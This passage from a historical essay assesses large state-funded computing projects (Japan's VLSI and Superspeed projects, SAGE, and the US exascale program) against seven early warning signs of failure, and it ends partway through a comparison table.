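The association applied for more than 1,000 patents, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Researchers from different companies were joint inventors on only 16 percent of the applications, while 58 percent named a single applicant. Tarui considered 16 percent a sign of significant cooperation, but researchers appear to have invented mostly alone or with colleagues from their own company.

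The new equipment is better evidence of success. By 1980 the project had produced three types of electron-beam machine that could draw lines of 1 micrometre or less. They proved most useful for making masks. Chipmakers printed the chips themselves with steppers, which use light. The association had wrongly believed that light could not draw such fine lines, but it had still commissioned a stepper from Nikon in 1976. Nikon finished it in 1978 and began shipping a commercial model with a resolution of 1 micrometre in 1980.

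Japan also became less dependent on foreign equipment. Imports made up 70 to 80 percent of the Japanese market for chip-making machines at the start of the project and about 50 percent in 1980, though the project itself had spent perhaps a quarter to a third of its money on American machines.

Japanese companies then took over the memory market. According to Okuyama, they sold 69.5 percent of the world's 64,000-bit chips in 1981, and Hitachi alone sold 40 percent. Their share of all dynamic memory chips, the main type used in computers, was 80 percent in 1987, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*.

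The project met its stated goal of developing the technology for VLSI chips. It did not deliver a million-bit chip by 1980, but the joint laboratory was responsible only for the basic technology. Hitachi was still developing its million-bit chip in 1984.

### Would the companies have done it anyway?

The market figures are weak evidence of the project's effect because Japanese chipmakers had other advantages. Hitachi was already researching a 64,000-bit chip in 1976, and one of its engineers had invented an important design for reducing electrical noise in memory chips in 1974. NTT started its own VLSI project with NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu in 1975. Japanese manufacturers also benefited from heavy investment in factories and strong domestic demand for consumer electronics.

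Daniel Okimoto, a political scientist quoted by Ray, thinks Japanese companies "probably would have made such advances anyway" and that the project mainly made them happen sooner. Even that speedup is hard to confirm. Hitachi began selling its 16,000-bit chip in 1976 and its 64,000-bit chip in 1980, a gap of four years instead of the usual three. The project may still have saved time if each generation was becoming harder to develop.

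The companies' own spending makes the effect of government funding harder to isolate. Mariko Sakakibara, in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, counts the work from 1975 to 1985 as one project that cost ¥130 billion, with a public share of 22 percent. That is about ¥29 billion, almost the same as in the four-year accounts, so the companies must have paid for nearly all the additional work. Okuyama confirms that the two company groups continued without subsidies until 1986. Public money may have persuaded them to invest more, or they may have invested without it.

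The organisers left Oki Electric out of the project partly because it was already in serious financial difficulty, so its later results cannot show what the five participating companies would have done without the project.

The stepper is the best evidence that the project made a difference. The association ordered Nikon's first one through a government contract, and NEC and Toshiba were the first commercial customers. Yoshida called Nikon's later success in the world market "a gift from this". He also said Nikon had long wanted to build such a machine, so the order may only have made it happen sooner. Okuyama argues that the company laboratories did more for Japan's memory industry than the joint laboratory did, and that their work helped all five companies become competitive at once.

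### What an outsider could see by July 1977

By July 1977, a third of the way through the project, outsiders had seen a public argument about the joint laboratory and heard plenty of pessimism, but had seen few results. The laboratory did not present its first electron-beam system until August 1978. *An Electron Beam Exposure System (VL-RI)* (Sumi, Ninomiya and colleagues, 1978) describes that system.

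Yet most of the seven signs were absent. The goal had not changed, there was no theory gap, and the companies were committed users. The project was not building a special-purpose computer that ordinary machines could overtake. Most researchers stayed for the full four years, although the National Academies report that it was hard to attract the companies' best people because the work was about catching up with IBM. The dispute over the laboratory's location caused delays, but the main accounts don't describe any published interim deadline that the project missed as a result.

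The lack of independent review was partly a false alarm. Executives from the five companies made the association's final decisions, and a committee of their managers chose the research topics and allocated the money. MITI checked detailed budgets and spending every year, much as it later did for ICOT. Customers were tougher to satisfy. When Hitachi tried to sell its 16,000-bit chip to IBM in 1978, IBM found a possible reliability problem, and Hitachi had to send two engineers to America with data showing that the chip was safe to use.

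### Sigma and the Superspeed Computer

MITI had much less success with Sigma, a five-year, ¥25 billion software project that began in October 1985. Japan expected a severe shortage of programmers, and Sigma was supposed to help by giving companies shared programming tools, standard UNIX workstations to run them on, and a network for exchanging software. By 1989, 189 companies were taking part. A new company began selling the results in 1990, but Ray reports that sales were negligible and did not cover its costs.

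Sigma had no obvious theory gap, because it mostly refined existing tools. Cusumano thought in 1989 that these modest goals made it likely to help the industry. But Sigma's tools were no better than those of the leading software houses, and companies that adopted them had to change both their software and their hardware. The manufacturers who were supposed to sell the workstations also sold competing systems.

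Sigma's main early warning sign was that it had no committed users. Its planners expected about 10,000 user sites, but many participating companies had joined to supply tools or equipment, and joining did not oblige them to use the system. Cusumano found that officials, managers and academics had led the early work without enough advice from experienced users. The VLSI companies, by contrast, were developing chips for their own factories and computers.

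The Superspeed Computer project began in January 1982 with a budget of ¥23 billion and was due to finish in fiscal 1989. Its goal was a scientific computer that could perform 10 billion floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers) per second. *Japanese project aims at supercomputer that executes 10 gflops* described this as about 20 times the speed of existing supercomputers. Six companies took part, and Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC shared the work of building the machine.

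The companies cooperated reluctantly. Callon found that engineers from NEC and Hitachi who visited a Fujitsu laboratory were not allowed to take the bus from the station, in case they overheard trade secrets. Fujitsu also refused to share detailed product information that the project needed. Even so, the final machine, PHI, exceeded the target by running four fast processors in parallel, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of Project on High-Speed Calculation for Science and Engineering*.

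The same companies were improving their commercial machines just as quickly. The table uses maximum speeds from the IPSJ Computer Museum's timeline.

| Announced | Commercial machine | Billion operations per second | Project target compared with this machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 1982 | Fujitsu VP-200 | 0.5 | 20 times as fast |
| April 1983 | NEC SX-2 | 1.3 | 7.7 times as fast |
| July 1987 | Hitachi S-820 | 3 | 3.3 times as fast |
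| December 1988 | Fujitsu VP2000 | 5 | Twice as fast |
| April 1989 | NEC SX-3 | 22 | Less than half as fast |

By autumn 1984, when the first third of the project ended, the planned lead had already fallen from 20 times to less than eight, a clear case of overtaken hardware. This was a false alarm for the stated goal, since PHI reached its target speed. But it was a good warning about the machine's commercial value, because NEC announced a product more than twice as fast as the target before the project was due to finish.

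## The SAGE air defence network, 1950 to 1963

MITI's Superspeed Computer met its technical target after losing most of its commercial value. SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) had a similar outcome on a far larger scale. The US Air Force got the computer network it had asked for, but by then bombers were no longer the main threat.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which designed the network, traces it to September 1949, when an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from a Soviet atomic test. Some critics claimed that the air defences under construction in late 1950 would stop only 5 to 30 percent of attacking bombers, according to McMullen's official history, *The Birth of SAGE, 1951-1958*.

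SAGE divided the country into sectors, each with a direction centre that worked in four steps:

1. Equipment at each radar station turned the radar's echoes into digital messages and sent them over telephone lines at 1,300 bits per second.
2. A computer at the direction centre combined the messages from several radars into a single track for each aircraft.
3. Operators watched the tracks on screens. They could point a light gun at one to ask for information or give it an identification number.
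4. Once an operator had assigned an interceptor to a target, the computer worked out a course and sent directions to the pilot.

The computer had to work in real time, finishing each calculation before the answer was out of date. A bomber flying at 600 miles per hour covers ten miles a minute, so a correct position that arrives a minute late is ten miles off.

### Whirlwind loses its first purpose

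The computer closest to doing this in 1950 was MIT's Whirlwind. It began in 1944 as part of a flight simulator for the Navy, which wanted one machine that could imitate any aircraft. Jay Forrester led the work, and his deputy was Robert Everett, who doubted DARPA's plans for AI 40 years later. The two men became more interested in the computer than in the simulator, which they never built.

Whirlwind was also expensive. *Project Whirlwind* (Redmond and Smith, 1975) puts its cost at about $5 million over five or six years. In 1949 a Pentagon panel estimated that the computer alone would cost $3 million, while ten other computers it examined cost between $95,000 and $695,000 each. Forrester had predicted roughly the final figure two or three years earlier, but the Navy had never wanted to spend so much. For the year beginning in July 1950, he asked for $1.15 million and the Navy offered less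 than $300,000.

The panel's three members came from General Electric, Chrysler and Bell Telephone Laboratories. In December 1949 they reported that Whirlwind lacked a "suitable end use" and recommended that the Navy stop paying for it unless one was found. They also complained that military research was neglecting real-time computing, although Whirlwind was closer to providing it than any other machine.

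A use for Whirlwind emerged three months later. On 6 March 1950 George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired an Air Force committee on air defence, proposed using the computer for experiments in that field and offered about $500,000. That money and $280,000 from the Navy kept Forrester's group together.

Whirlwind's move from flight simulation to air defence fits one of the seven signs, a replaced target, but it was a false alarm. So was the project's high cost, which is not one of the seven. Still, the panel's advice was not foolish. Mina Rees, who oversaw the project for the Navy, later said of Forrester's group, "They were lucky." Without the Soviet bomb, Whirlwind would probably have become a much smaller project for scientific calculation.

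Redmond and Smith are more sympathetic to Forrester. MITRE, a company that grew out of SAGE, gave them a grant to write their history and issued the book while Everett was the company's president. But they quote the Navy's complaints at length, and the cost comparison comes from the panel.

### Core memory and the Cape Cod trials

Whirlwind's weakest part was its memory, which stored each binary digit as a spot of electric charge inside a vacuum tube. These storage tubes were unreliable, and in mid-1950 the machine could hold only 256 words of 16 digits each. An air defence computer had to store the positions of many aircraft without losing them during an attack.

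Forrester's solution was magnetic-core memory, a grid of wires with a tiny magnetic ring at each crossing. A ring stores a 1 when magnetised in one direction and a 0 when magnetised in the other. To write to a ring, the computer sends half the necessary current along one row and half along one column. Only the ring where the two wires cross receives enough current to reverse its magnetism. A grid of 32 rows and 32 columns needs 64 wires to select any of 1,024 rings. The rings also keep their magnetism without power, unlike stored charge, which leaks away.

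Whirlwind got its first bank of core memory on 8 August 1953, according to MITRE. An article on Pocket says such improvements reduced the computer's downtime and soon made it four times as fast as its original design.

Lincoln Laboratory tested the rest of the idea on a small scale. In September 1950, when the laboratory was still only a proposal, engineers at Hanscom Field, near Boston, demonstrated that radar data could be fed to a digital computer. They then connected Whirlwind to radars around Cape Cod. Formal trials ran from October 1953 to June 1954, with test flights on two afternoons a week. For the first stage, Lincoln planned to track up to 64 aircraft with one long-range radar and two short-range ones. In later tests, Air Force bombers acted as attackers and interceptors flew up to meet them.

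The National Security Council approved automating air defence on 6 October 1953, just as these trials were starting. The Air Force did not publish its operational plan for SAGE until March 1955, nine months after the trials ended, and the first production computer arrived in June 1956. The government had therefore decided to build a network before the trials produced results, but it had not yet committed most of the money.

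The Air Force was less patient about testing the full-size system. In late 1954 some staff at Air Defense Command, which would operate SAGE, suggested completing and testing the first five sectors before building the rest. The command rejected the idea because it would take too long. By the end of 1957, eight sites had their computers, but none was in operation yet. The Cape Cod trials had shown that the method worked, but could not show how hard writing programs for a national network would be.

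### What an outsider could see by October 1953

SAGE had no schedule for the whole network until January 1954, when Air Defense Command planned to open the last centre on 31 January 1961. The first third of the period from Valley's offer in March 1950 to that planned opening ended in late October 1953. Much of the evidence was secret, so an outsider would have needed a security clearance to see it.

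SAGE had a theory gap at the start, because no real-time digital computer was in operation in 1950. As a warning sign, it was a false alarm, and core memory had largely closed the gap before the first third of the project was over. Engineers knew exactly what the memory had to do and could count how often it failed.

The project had a committed user, although not a very enthusiastic one. The Air Force was paying for the research, but Air Defense Command preferred a rival system, which the University of Michigan was developing from a British design. That system would have left control of the air battle to about 25 local centres, while Lincoln wanted fewer than ten. The Air Force dropped the Michigan system in May 1953, telling the command's general only that this was "for reasons which will not be enumerated here".

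Outside committees judged the work of Lincoln's scientists. One, led by the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, reported in May 1953 that air defence needed improving but saw no need to hurry. In July, another, led by an Army general, called existing plans entirely inadequate. There was no sign that experts were leaving. The loudest public dispute, in newspapers and magazines in spring 1953, was over whether air defence would take money from the bomber force.

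The other two signs were also absent. No ordinary commercial machine was catching up with Whirlwind, and the project had no published milestones to miss.

### A year lost to programming

SAGE did miss its deadlines, but the delays came later and were secret. The table combines the plans McMullen reports with the completion date from his sequel, *Command and Control Planning, 1958-1965*.

| Date of plan | First centre due | Last centre due | Direction centres |
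| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 1954 | January 1957 | January 1961 | 46 |
| March 1955 | March 1957 | November 1960 | 32 |
| December 1955 | July 1957 | March 1962 | 32 |
| December 1956 | July 1958 | March 1962 | 32 |
| November 1957 | July 1958 | September 1963 | 29 |
| Actual dates | June 1958 | December 1961 | 22 or 23 |

If the period for early signs begins with the government's approval in October 1953, it ends in March 1956. By then the first centre was six months behind the original plan. The equipment that sent radar data to the centres was also late. Its maker, Burroughs, had expected the simplest version to need 800 vacuum tubes, but by the end of 1955 the design had grown to 3,300. These delays would not count as slipped milestones, because the Air Force had not published the dates.

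The longest delay to the first centre came from software. In June 1956 Lincoln Laboratory admitted that the master program, due that August, would not be ready until July 1957. The laboratory did not have enough programmers or enough time on the prototype computer.

In *Production of Large Computer Programs*, Herbert Benington, who worked on the software, explains the mistake. Lincoln had already written an experimental program of 35,000 instructions that performed the basic functions of air defence, and 20 people understood it in detail. Lincoln then tried to go straight to a program of more than 100,000 instructions on a new computer. Benington thought that moving the experimental program to the new computer first and expanding it gradually would have halved the cost of the software.

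The software and its supporting tools eventually reached nearly half a million instructions. Benington's group could not produce them for less than $50 each, while other programmers at the time were aiming for under $1. At $50 for every instruction, the total would be about $25 million, or 2 percent of the $1.128 billion that Air Defense Command estimated in 1954 for the 46 centres. The software still delayed the first centre by a year.

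The New York sector began operating on 26 June 1958, almost 18 months later than first planned. Its computer had too little memory, and machines of that design could track only about 100 aircraft at once instead of the specified 400. The Air Force had already ordered a core memory eight times as large, which it planned to add to the early machines.

The last direction centre opened in December 1961, 11 months after the original deadline, but the network had only about half the planned number of centres. The Air Force built fewer partly because each computer could handle more radars than Lincoln had expected, which allowed larger sectors, and partly because of later cuts to air defence spending. Sources disagree about when the network was complete and how many sites it had. The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998) counts 22 centres, the last finished in 1963,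 and the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* counts 23 sites in the United States and Canada.

Estimates of the cost vary much more. In 1958 Air Defense Command expected to spend $2.195 billion by mid-1964, nearly twice the 1954 estimate for a network with fewer centres. The Computer Museum History Center gives $8 billion in 1964 dollars. The higher figure probably includes more of the radars, weapons or running costs. The Air Force expected to pay $148 million a year for telephone lines alone, or about $1.5 billion over ten years.

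### Bombers give way to missiles

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, eight months before the New York sector opened. A country that could put a satellite into orbit could probably build a missile able to reach America. SAGE could not detect such missiles or direct a defence against them. Its direction centres were huge concrete blockhouses above ground, so a few missiles could also cripple the defence against bombers before the bombers arrived.

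As early as October 1952, General Benjamin Chidlaw, the head of Air Defense Command, argued that an automatic network like SAGE was too far in the future to help against bombers. He recommended redirecting the work towards ballistic missiles and using the Michigan system in the meantime. His warning came a year before the end of the project's first third, but it fits none of the seven signs, because they can suggest that a project will miss its goal but not that the goal will lose its importance.

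The Air Force tried to protect the network. In the spring of 1958, before the first centre opened, IBM announced a computer that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes. IBM claimed it would be seven times as fast, and it was small enough to put underground. Air Defense Command planned ten bomb-resistant centres that would use the new computer, at an extra cost of $272 million, but the Air Force cancelled them in March 1960.

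In May 1961 Pentagon researchers advised the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to keep SAGE only as a "pre-battle system" and spend more on a backup that might survive an attack. McMullen finds it ironic that the last direction centre opened just as plans for operating without SAGE were taking shape. Air Force Magazine (1964) reported that only 15 sectors remained in the United States by September 1964.

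SAGE never faced a real raid, so how well it would have worked against bombers is also uncertain. In 1952 a group of about 30 scientists, some from Lincoln Laboratory, estimated that the defences then planned would destroy at most 20 percent of attacking bombers. They thought automatic control, better interceptors and new missiles could raise this to 60 to 70 percent. Even then, 30 to 40 of every 100 bombers would get through, and each might carry a nuclear bomb.

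General Stanley Mickelsen, who commanded the Army's anti-aircraft weapons, warned in 1955 that SAGE would be "dangerously sensitive" to jammed radars and broken communications, though he was also fighting to keep the Air Force from controlling his weapons. In 1957 members of Congress asked about published reports that SAGE was slow and inadequate, and McMullen writes that Air Force witnesses "made no stirring defense" of it. McMullen himself judges that SAGE greatly improved radar surveillance.

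SAGE passes the first test of success because the Air Force got a working network in which computers tracked aircraft and guided interceptors. It also passes the second because of its by-products. Core memory became the standard computer memory for about two decades, and thousands of programmers worked on SAGE between the early 1950s and the mid-1960s. Benington thought that a large data-processing project in the 1970s would probably have at least one of these programmers on its staff.

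It is much harder to argue that SAGE was worth the money. The network watched for bombers into the 1980s, and the Soviet Union might have relied on them more if America had left itself undefended. But by 1961 the Pentagon was planning for a war in which missiles would destroy the network at the start. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, had argued in 1953 that spending the money on American bombers would protect the country better.

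## The US exascale program, 2016 to 2024

An exascale computer performs at least a billion billion calculations per second, a speed called one exaflop. The US Department of Energy wanted such machines for its national laboratories, which simulate nuclear weapons, reactors, new materials and the climate. In 2016 it started the Exascale Computing Project to write the software and help companies develop the hardware. The laboratories bought the computers under separate contracts.

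Messina (2016), the project's director at the time, listed what a "capable" exascale system had to do:

- solve scientific problems 50 times faster, or 50 times more complex, than the department's 20-petaflop machines could (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop)
- use no more than 20 to 30 megawatts of power
- suffer faults no more than once a week on average
- come in at least two different designs.

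Fifty times 20 petaflops is one exaflop, but Messina (2017), in *The U.S. D.O.E. Exascale Computing Project*, ruled out any target score on LINPACK, the benchmark used to rank supercomputers by how fast they solve a huge set of equations. Messina did promise that at least one exascale machine would arrive in 2021.

### The obstacles DARPA's study found

In 2007 DARPA, whose Strategic Computing program had ended in a federal push for faster supercomputers, paid for a study of exascale computing. The study group wanted a machine by 2015 but could not design a practical one. It named power, memory, parallelism and reliability as the obstacles. Geist, a computer scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalls "serious concern" in 2009 that exascale systems might be impossible. In 2022 Oak Ridge's Frontier became the first computer confirmed to reach an exaflop.

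The study allowed 20 megawatts per exaflop so that electricity would not cost more than the computer. According to *Frontier* (2023), a conference paper on the machine's design, a supercomputer cost about $100 million and lasted five years, or $20 million a year, and a megawatt of electricity cost about $1 million a year. An exaflop machine made from existing parts would have needed more than 600 megawatts, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021). Designs using the technology expected by 2015 still needed 68 to 155 megawatts.

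Graphics processors closed most of that gap. They apply one instruction to many numbers at once, so they use less energy per calculation than ordinary processors. Kogge and Dally, who both helped write the study, calculated in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (2022) that a machine 6.7 times as large as Summit, which Oak Ridge installed in 2018, would have reached an exaflop at about 67 megawatts. That matched the study's best design. Frontier needed 19 megawatts per exaflop, making it about three and a half times as efficient as Summit.

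Memory was an obstacle because moving a number from memory to the processor takes far more time and energy than doing arithmetic with it. Frontier's designers stacked memory chips and mounted them beside the graphics processors, which raised the rate of data movement about tenfold. But stacked memory is expensive, and memory already accounted for over a quarter of Frontier's cost. The department could not afford the study's goal of 1,000 times as much memory as the first petaflop machines. Kogge and Dally found that the amount of memory per unit of computing speed had fallen more than tenfold since 2008.

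The study group worried about parallelism because processor clocks had stopped getting faster, so an exaflop would require about a billion simultaneous calculations. The largest application in 2009 could manage about 100,000. Frontier has 37,632 graphics processors, each with 220 compute units that run 64 threads apiece, for a total of about 530 million threads, and each thread can do two operations at a time. Programmers do not have to organise all of these threads themselves. A physicist simulating a plasma cloud can divide it into 37,632 blocks, one for each processor, and each processor spreads the work on its block across its threads.

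Frontier did worst on reliability. Programs on large machines regularly save their progress so they can restart from the last saved point after a fault. The study projected a hardware failure every 24 minutes, or every four hours if parts became ten times as reliable. If saving took longer than the time between failures, a program would never finish. Oak Ridge's 2021 account, written while Frontier was being installed, treats the problem as solved because fast storage beside the processors had cut saving time from minutes to seconds. The 2023 conference paper reports that the machine "struggles" and that its failure rate was not much better than one every four hours.

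That is about 40 failures a week, against a target of one. By February 2017 Messina had changed the target from the average fault rate to the "perceived" rate, so faults that software hid from users no longer counted. Few of the 40 failures would affect a program running on a small part of Frontier, but many more than one a week would probably affect a program using the whole machine. Frontier was still usable, since failures every few hours do little harm to a program that can save its work in seconds.

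### Criteria set in advance

Two of the project's four formal success criteria concerned applications, one concerned supporting software, and one concerned research by chip and computer makers. None covered power or reliability. *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024), the final update by the project's last director, gives the results.

| Criterion | Minimum for success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
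| 11 applications run at least 50 times faster | 6 | 9 |
| 14 other applications solve a set problem on an exascale machine | 7 | 10 |
| 76 software products earn points for working in the laboratories' systems | 34 of 68 points | 55 |
| Companies complete 267 research milestones | 214 | 267 |

For the first criterion, each team defined a "figure of merit" for how much scientific work its program did per second, and measured it on one of the department's older machines and then on an exascale machine. The team could achieve the speed-up by solving the same problem 50 times faster, a problem 50 times larger in the same time, or a mixture of both.

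The problems were specific enough for an outsider to check. The team behind QMCPACK, a program that simulates materials, set out to calculate the binding energy of a 1,024-atom block of nickel oxide, to a specified accuracy, in about a day of computing. Nobody could have written a comparable test for common sense in 1983, or for a correct simulation of a human brain in 2013.

Dozens of experts from outside the project checked the results. After a team completed its run, it wrote a report, which an expert reviewed. The team answered the criticisms, and the expert sent a final verdict to a government official for approval. This process took one to three months. Heroux, who led the software work, describes a similar outside assessment for the software scores. Outside experts also reviewed the whole project every year, and a final review in April 2024 found it had met all its criteria.

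The minimums were generous, since the project could have passed even if five of its 11 main applications had fallen short. Diachin concedes that some of the set problems could have been better defined and that the paperwork at first burdened the research teams heavily. But the project comfortably passed every minimum, and it could not have quietly lowered them after a disappointing result.

### Six companies and six laboratories

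The department paid companies to improve chips and networks that they could also sell to others, rather than trying to build its own processors. In June 2017 the Department of Energy (2017) announced contracts worth $258 million with AMD, Cray, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA. The companies had to pay at least 40 percent of the cost, which brought the total to at least $430 million over three years.

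These contracts, called PathForward, followed two earlier rounds. Diachin traces the design of Frontier's AMD processors to the earlier rounds, and its network, Cray's Slingshot, to both those rounds and PathForward. This is good evidence that public money contributed to Frontier, but it is harder to tell how much the companies would have done without it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Non-Proprietary Companion to the Q1 CY2021 PathForward Final Assessment* leaves out commercial secrets, so outsiders can read only part of the evidence.

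The future users ran the project. The directors of six national laboratories signed an agreement on what each lab would do, and their scientists wrote many of the applications. The department's Office of Science and its agency responsible for nuclear weapons funded the project, and both needed the computers for existing work. One of Messina's criteria for choosing an application was that someone "really cares" about using it for important decisions.

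### Frontier's results

Frontier was the more conventional of the department's first two exascale machines. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had bought Cray, built it at Oak Ridge with AMD processors. It had about 60 million parts, and shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic forced staff to spend hundreds of hours calling suppliers. They were often short of parts other than the expensive processors, according to insideHPC's *Getting to Exascale Day 2022 with an Exascale System Wasn’t Easy* (2022).

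In May 2022 Frontier scored 1.1 exaflops on LINPACK while using 21.1 megawatts. It ranked first for speed, and a small test version of it ranked first for energy efficiency. China may have reached an exaflop earlier, but The Next Platform's *At Long Last, HPC Officially Breaks The Exascale Barrier* notes that no benchmark result had been submitted for either of two rumoured Chinese machines.

Oak Ridge began installing Frontier in autumn 2021, so the machine met that year's deadline only if delivery means the arrival of hardware. The project's teams did not all have access to the full machine until April 2023. They then made quick progress, and by September the Exascale Computing Project (2023) reported that it had reached the minimum on all four criteria.

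The table shows the speed-ups that *Frontier* reports for five of the 11 main applications.

| Application | What it simulates | Older machine | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WarpX | Plasma-based particle accelerators | Cori | 500 times |
| EXAALT | Materials for fusion reactors | Mira | 398.5 times |
| ExaSky | The large-scale structure of the universe | Theta | 234 times |
| WDMApp | Plasma inside fusion reactors | Titan | 150 times |
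| ExaSMR | Small nuclear reactors | Titan | 70 times |

By the end of the project, nine applications had speed-ups of between 70 and 3,467 times, with a median of 334.

Better software produced much of this gain. The EXAALT team rewrote the most demanding part of its program, which made it about 25 times faster on the same graphics processor. That leaves a factor of about 16 (398.5 divided by 25) for the larger machine and everything else. WarpX's 500-fold gain is measured against an older program, Warp, so it also combines new software with new hardware. These speed-ups are fair evidence for a project that was mostly about software, but they exaggerate how much faster Frontier itself was.

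The project's budget was $1.81 billion, excluding the computers, and Diachin expected about $30 million of it to remain unspent. The department's call for bids set a limit of $400 million to $600 million for a machine, so the three it bought would together have cost roughly as much as the project. Managers extended the project's schedule twice, by three months each time, because the exascale machines were late, and the two extensions cost $58 million. Diachin's description of the project as "on time, under budget" refers to this extended schedule.

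### Aurora, promised for 2018 and opened in 2025

Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, was supposed to be the first machine to reach an exaflop. The department ordered it from Intel in 2015 for $200 million as a 180-petaflop machine based on a new Intel processor, Knights Hill.

| Date | Promise or event |
| --- | --- |
| 2015 | Intel promises 180 petaflops in 2018 |
| October 2017 | The department plans more than 1 exaflop instead, with delivery in early 2021 and full acceptance in early 2022 |
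| November 2017 | Intel drops Knights Hill |
| 2019 | The department, Intel and Cray promise 1 exaflop by the end of 2021 |
| 2020 | Intel delays Aurora's new graphics processor by at least a year |
| June 2023 | Installation of the hardware ends |
| May 2024 | Aurora scores 1.012 exaflops |
| January 2025 | Aurora opens to researchers |

Aurora opened at least six years after its first promised date and three years after its second. The basic cause of both delays was Intel's struggle to move to smaller circuits, first with the manufacturing process that Knights Hill needed and then with the next one. Feldman (2017) suspected the first problem in *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be Americas First Exascale System*, a month before Intel dropped Knights Hill. The redesigned machine cost more than $500 million, according to DatacenterDynamics.

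Independent reviewers did not foresee the second delay. Feldman quotes the committee that reviewed the new plan in 2017 as seeing "a credible path to success". In *Argonne's Aurora Exascale Computer* (August 2019), Coghlan, who directed Argonne's side of the work, still described the machine as on track for 2021. The reviewers could judge the design but had little control over whether Intel's factories would work.

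The program succeeded anyway because it had planned for at least two designs from the start. Frontier used AMD chips, which were made in other manufacturers' factories, so Intel's problems did not affect it. All 16 successful civilian applications met their targets on Frontier. By May 2024, only two teams had also done so on Aurora, which opened to researchers generally only after the project's technical work had ended.

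Using different processors in Frontier and Aurora gave only partial protection against delay. Both machines used Cray's Slingshot network, so a serious fault in it could have delayed both. The different processors also created a great deal of work for programmers, because AMD, Intel and NVIDIA each have their own programming tools. Many teams wrote their code in a general form that software libraries could adapt to each company's chips. Without that work, a team that had prepared for Aurora could not have moved easily to Frontier.

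### The warning signs in 2018

Messina (2017) described the effort as a seven-year project, so its first third lasted two years and four months. The project began in 2016, which puts the end of that period between May 2018 and April 2019, depending on the start month used. The cancellation of Aurora in its original form was public well before then.

Aurora's slipped milestone was a false alarm about the exascale program, which did not depend on Aurora or Intel. An outsider still had good reason to worry. The original Aurora belonged to an earlier purchasing program for machines below an exaflop, but by October 2017 the department was planning to make its replacement the country's first exascale computer. The slip was a good warning about Aurora and Intel themselves, since Intel was late again with the replacement.

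Aurora's target became harder, and rewording the fault-rate target slightly weakened a secondary requirement. Neither change replaced the program's goal of running applications 50 times faster.

There was no theory gap by 2016, although many experts would have seen one in 2009. *Top Ten Exascale Research Challenges* (2014), a report by the department's scientific advisers (ASCAC), found that the United States had the technical foundation for exascale systems, but that gradual improvement "will not be adequate". Oak Ridge had been running Titan, a large machine with graphics processors, since 2012. Engineers had to make known components more efficient and connect more of them, and they could measure their progress in watts.

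The other four signs were also absent. The program had outside reviewers and committed users, and specialists were joining it. More than 800 researchers were working on it by September 2017. Commercial machines were unlikely to overtake its hardware, which used slightly modified commercial chips. The Department of Energy therefore benefited whenever mass-market chips improved, whereas ICOT had paid for special processors that the mass market caught up with.

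Counting from 2016 makes the program look more punctual than it was. The target date was 2015 in DARPA's study and 2018 at a workshop described in the Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*. Frontier missed the first date by seven years and the second by four. But before 2016 the department had not started a fixed-term project. It was paying for studies and relatively small contracts, and it committed most of the money only after these had reduced the main technical risks.

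### An easier goal than intelligence

Exascale was an easier kind of goal than machine intelligence or a simulated brain. Engineers already had working computers and wanted to increase their measured speed, so the program's success is weak evidence that the same management could have rescued the Fifth Generation or the Human Brain Project. Outside experts and strict criteria could have shown sooner that those projects were failing, but could not have supplied the missing science, such as a theory of common sense.

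Kogge and Dally make the narrower criticism that Frontier reached exascale only for programs dominated by arithmetic. Programs that constantly fetch data from memory gained much less, because memory had not kept pace with processors. Both had reason to defend the broader definition of exascale in their 2008 study, and Dally worked for NVIDIA, AMD's main rival in graphics processors. But their figures on memory agree with the account in *Frontier*, which also says the department had to give up on increasing everything 1,000-fold.

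The application results are good evidence against the charge that the program merely chased a benchmark. The project had chosen applications from many fields, including some that depend heavily on memory, and nine of the 11 main ones improved their performance more than 50-fold. WarpX could previously simulate one stage of a plasma accelerator in full detail, and on Frontier it could simulate a chain of tens of stages. Researchers need such chains to design a compact accelerator, so this was a new scientific capability as well as a faster calculation. However, the two criteria for applications measured only whether an application could solve a chosen problem or how quickly, and did not require anyone to make a discovery with it.

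The deadlines also hurt research. Diachin writes that absorbing existing research programs into the project favoured short-term goals over longer-term ones. In September 2020 an advisory subcommittee recommended keeping the project's staff and encouraging them to return to "blue sky research", according to a retrospective by the former director Kothe (2025). The department had no coordinated plan for what would follow, and the project lost some key people before it ended. By May 2024 about half of the application teams had secured at least 50 percent of their former funding.

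## Which signs separated the failures from the successes

No sign appeared in all three failures and in none of the successes. A theory gap came closest, appearing in all three failures but also in SAGE, which succeeded. Slipped milestones were the least useful sign, because the only project that had missed a published date by the end of its first third was the exascale program, which succeeded.

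The table scores each project as it stood a third of the way through. "Disputed" means the evidence fits only part of the sign's definition. The signs at the top best separate the failures from the successes.

| Sign | Fifth Generation (July 1985) | Strategic Computing (February 1987) | Human Brain Project (January 2017) | VLSI (July 1977) | SAGE (October 1953) | Exascale (2018 or 2019) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
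| Theory gap | Present: McCarthy's review, 1983 | Present: Brooks and Everett's dissent, December 1984 | Present: Frégnac and Laurent's critique, September 2014 | Absent: 1-micrometre prototype, 1969 | Present: no real-time computer in 1950, though core memory worked by August 1953 | Absent: Titan running since 2012 |
| No independent review | Disputed: ICOT set its own direction from 1982, but MITI held the money | Present: DARPA judged its own results and chose its advisers, 1986 | Present: board members funded their own projects, reported March 2015 | Disputed: companies allocated the money from 1976, but MITI checked budgets | Absent: outside committees reported, May and July 1953 | Absent: outside committee reviewed Aurora, 2017 |
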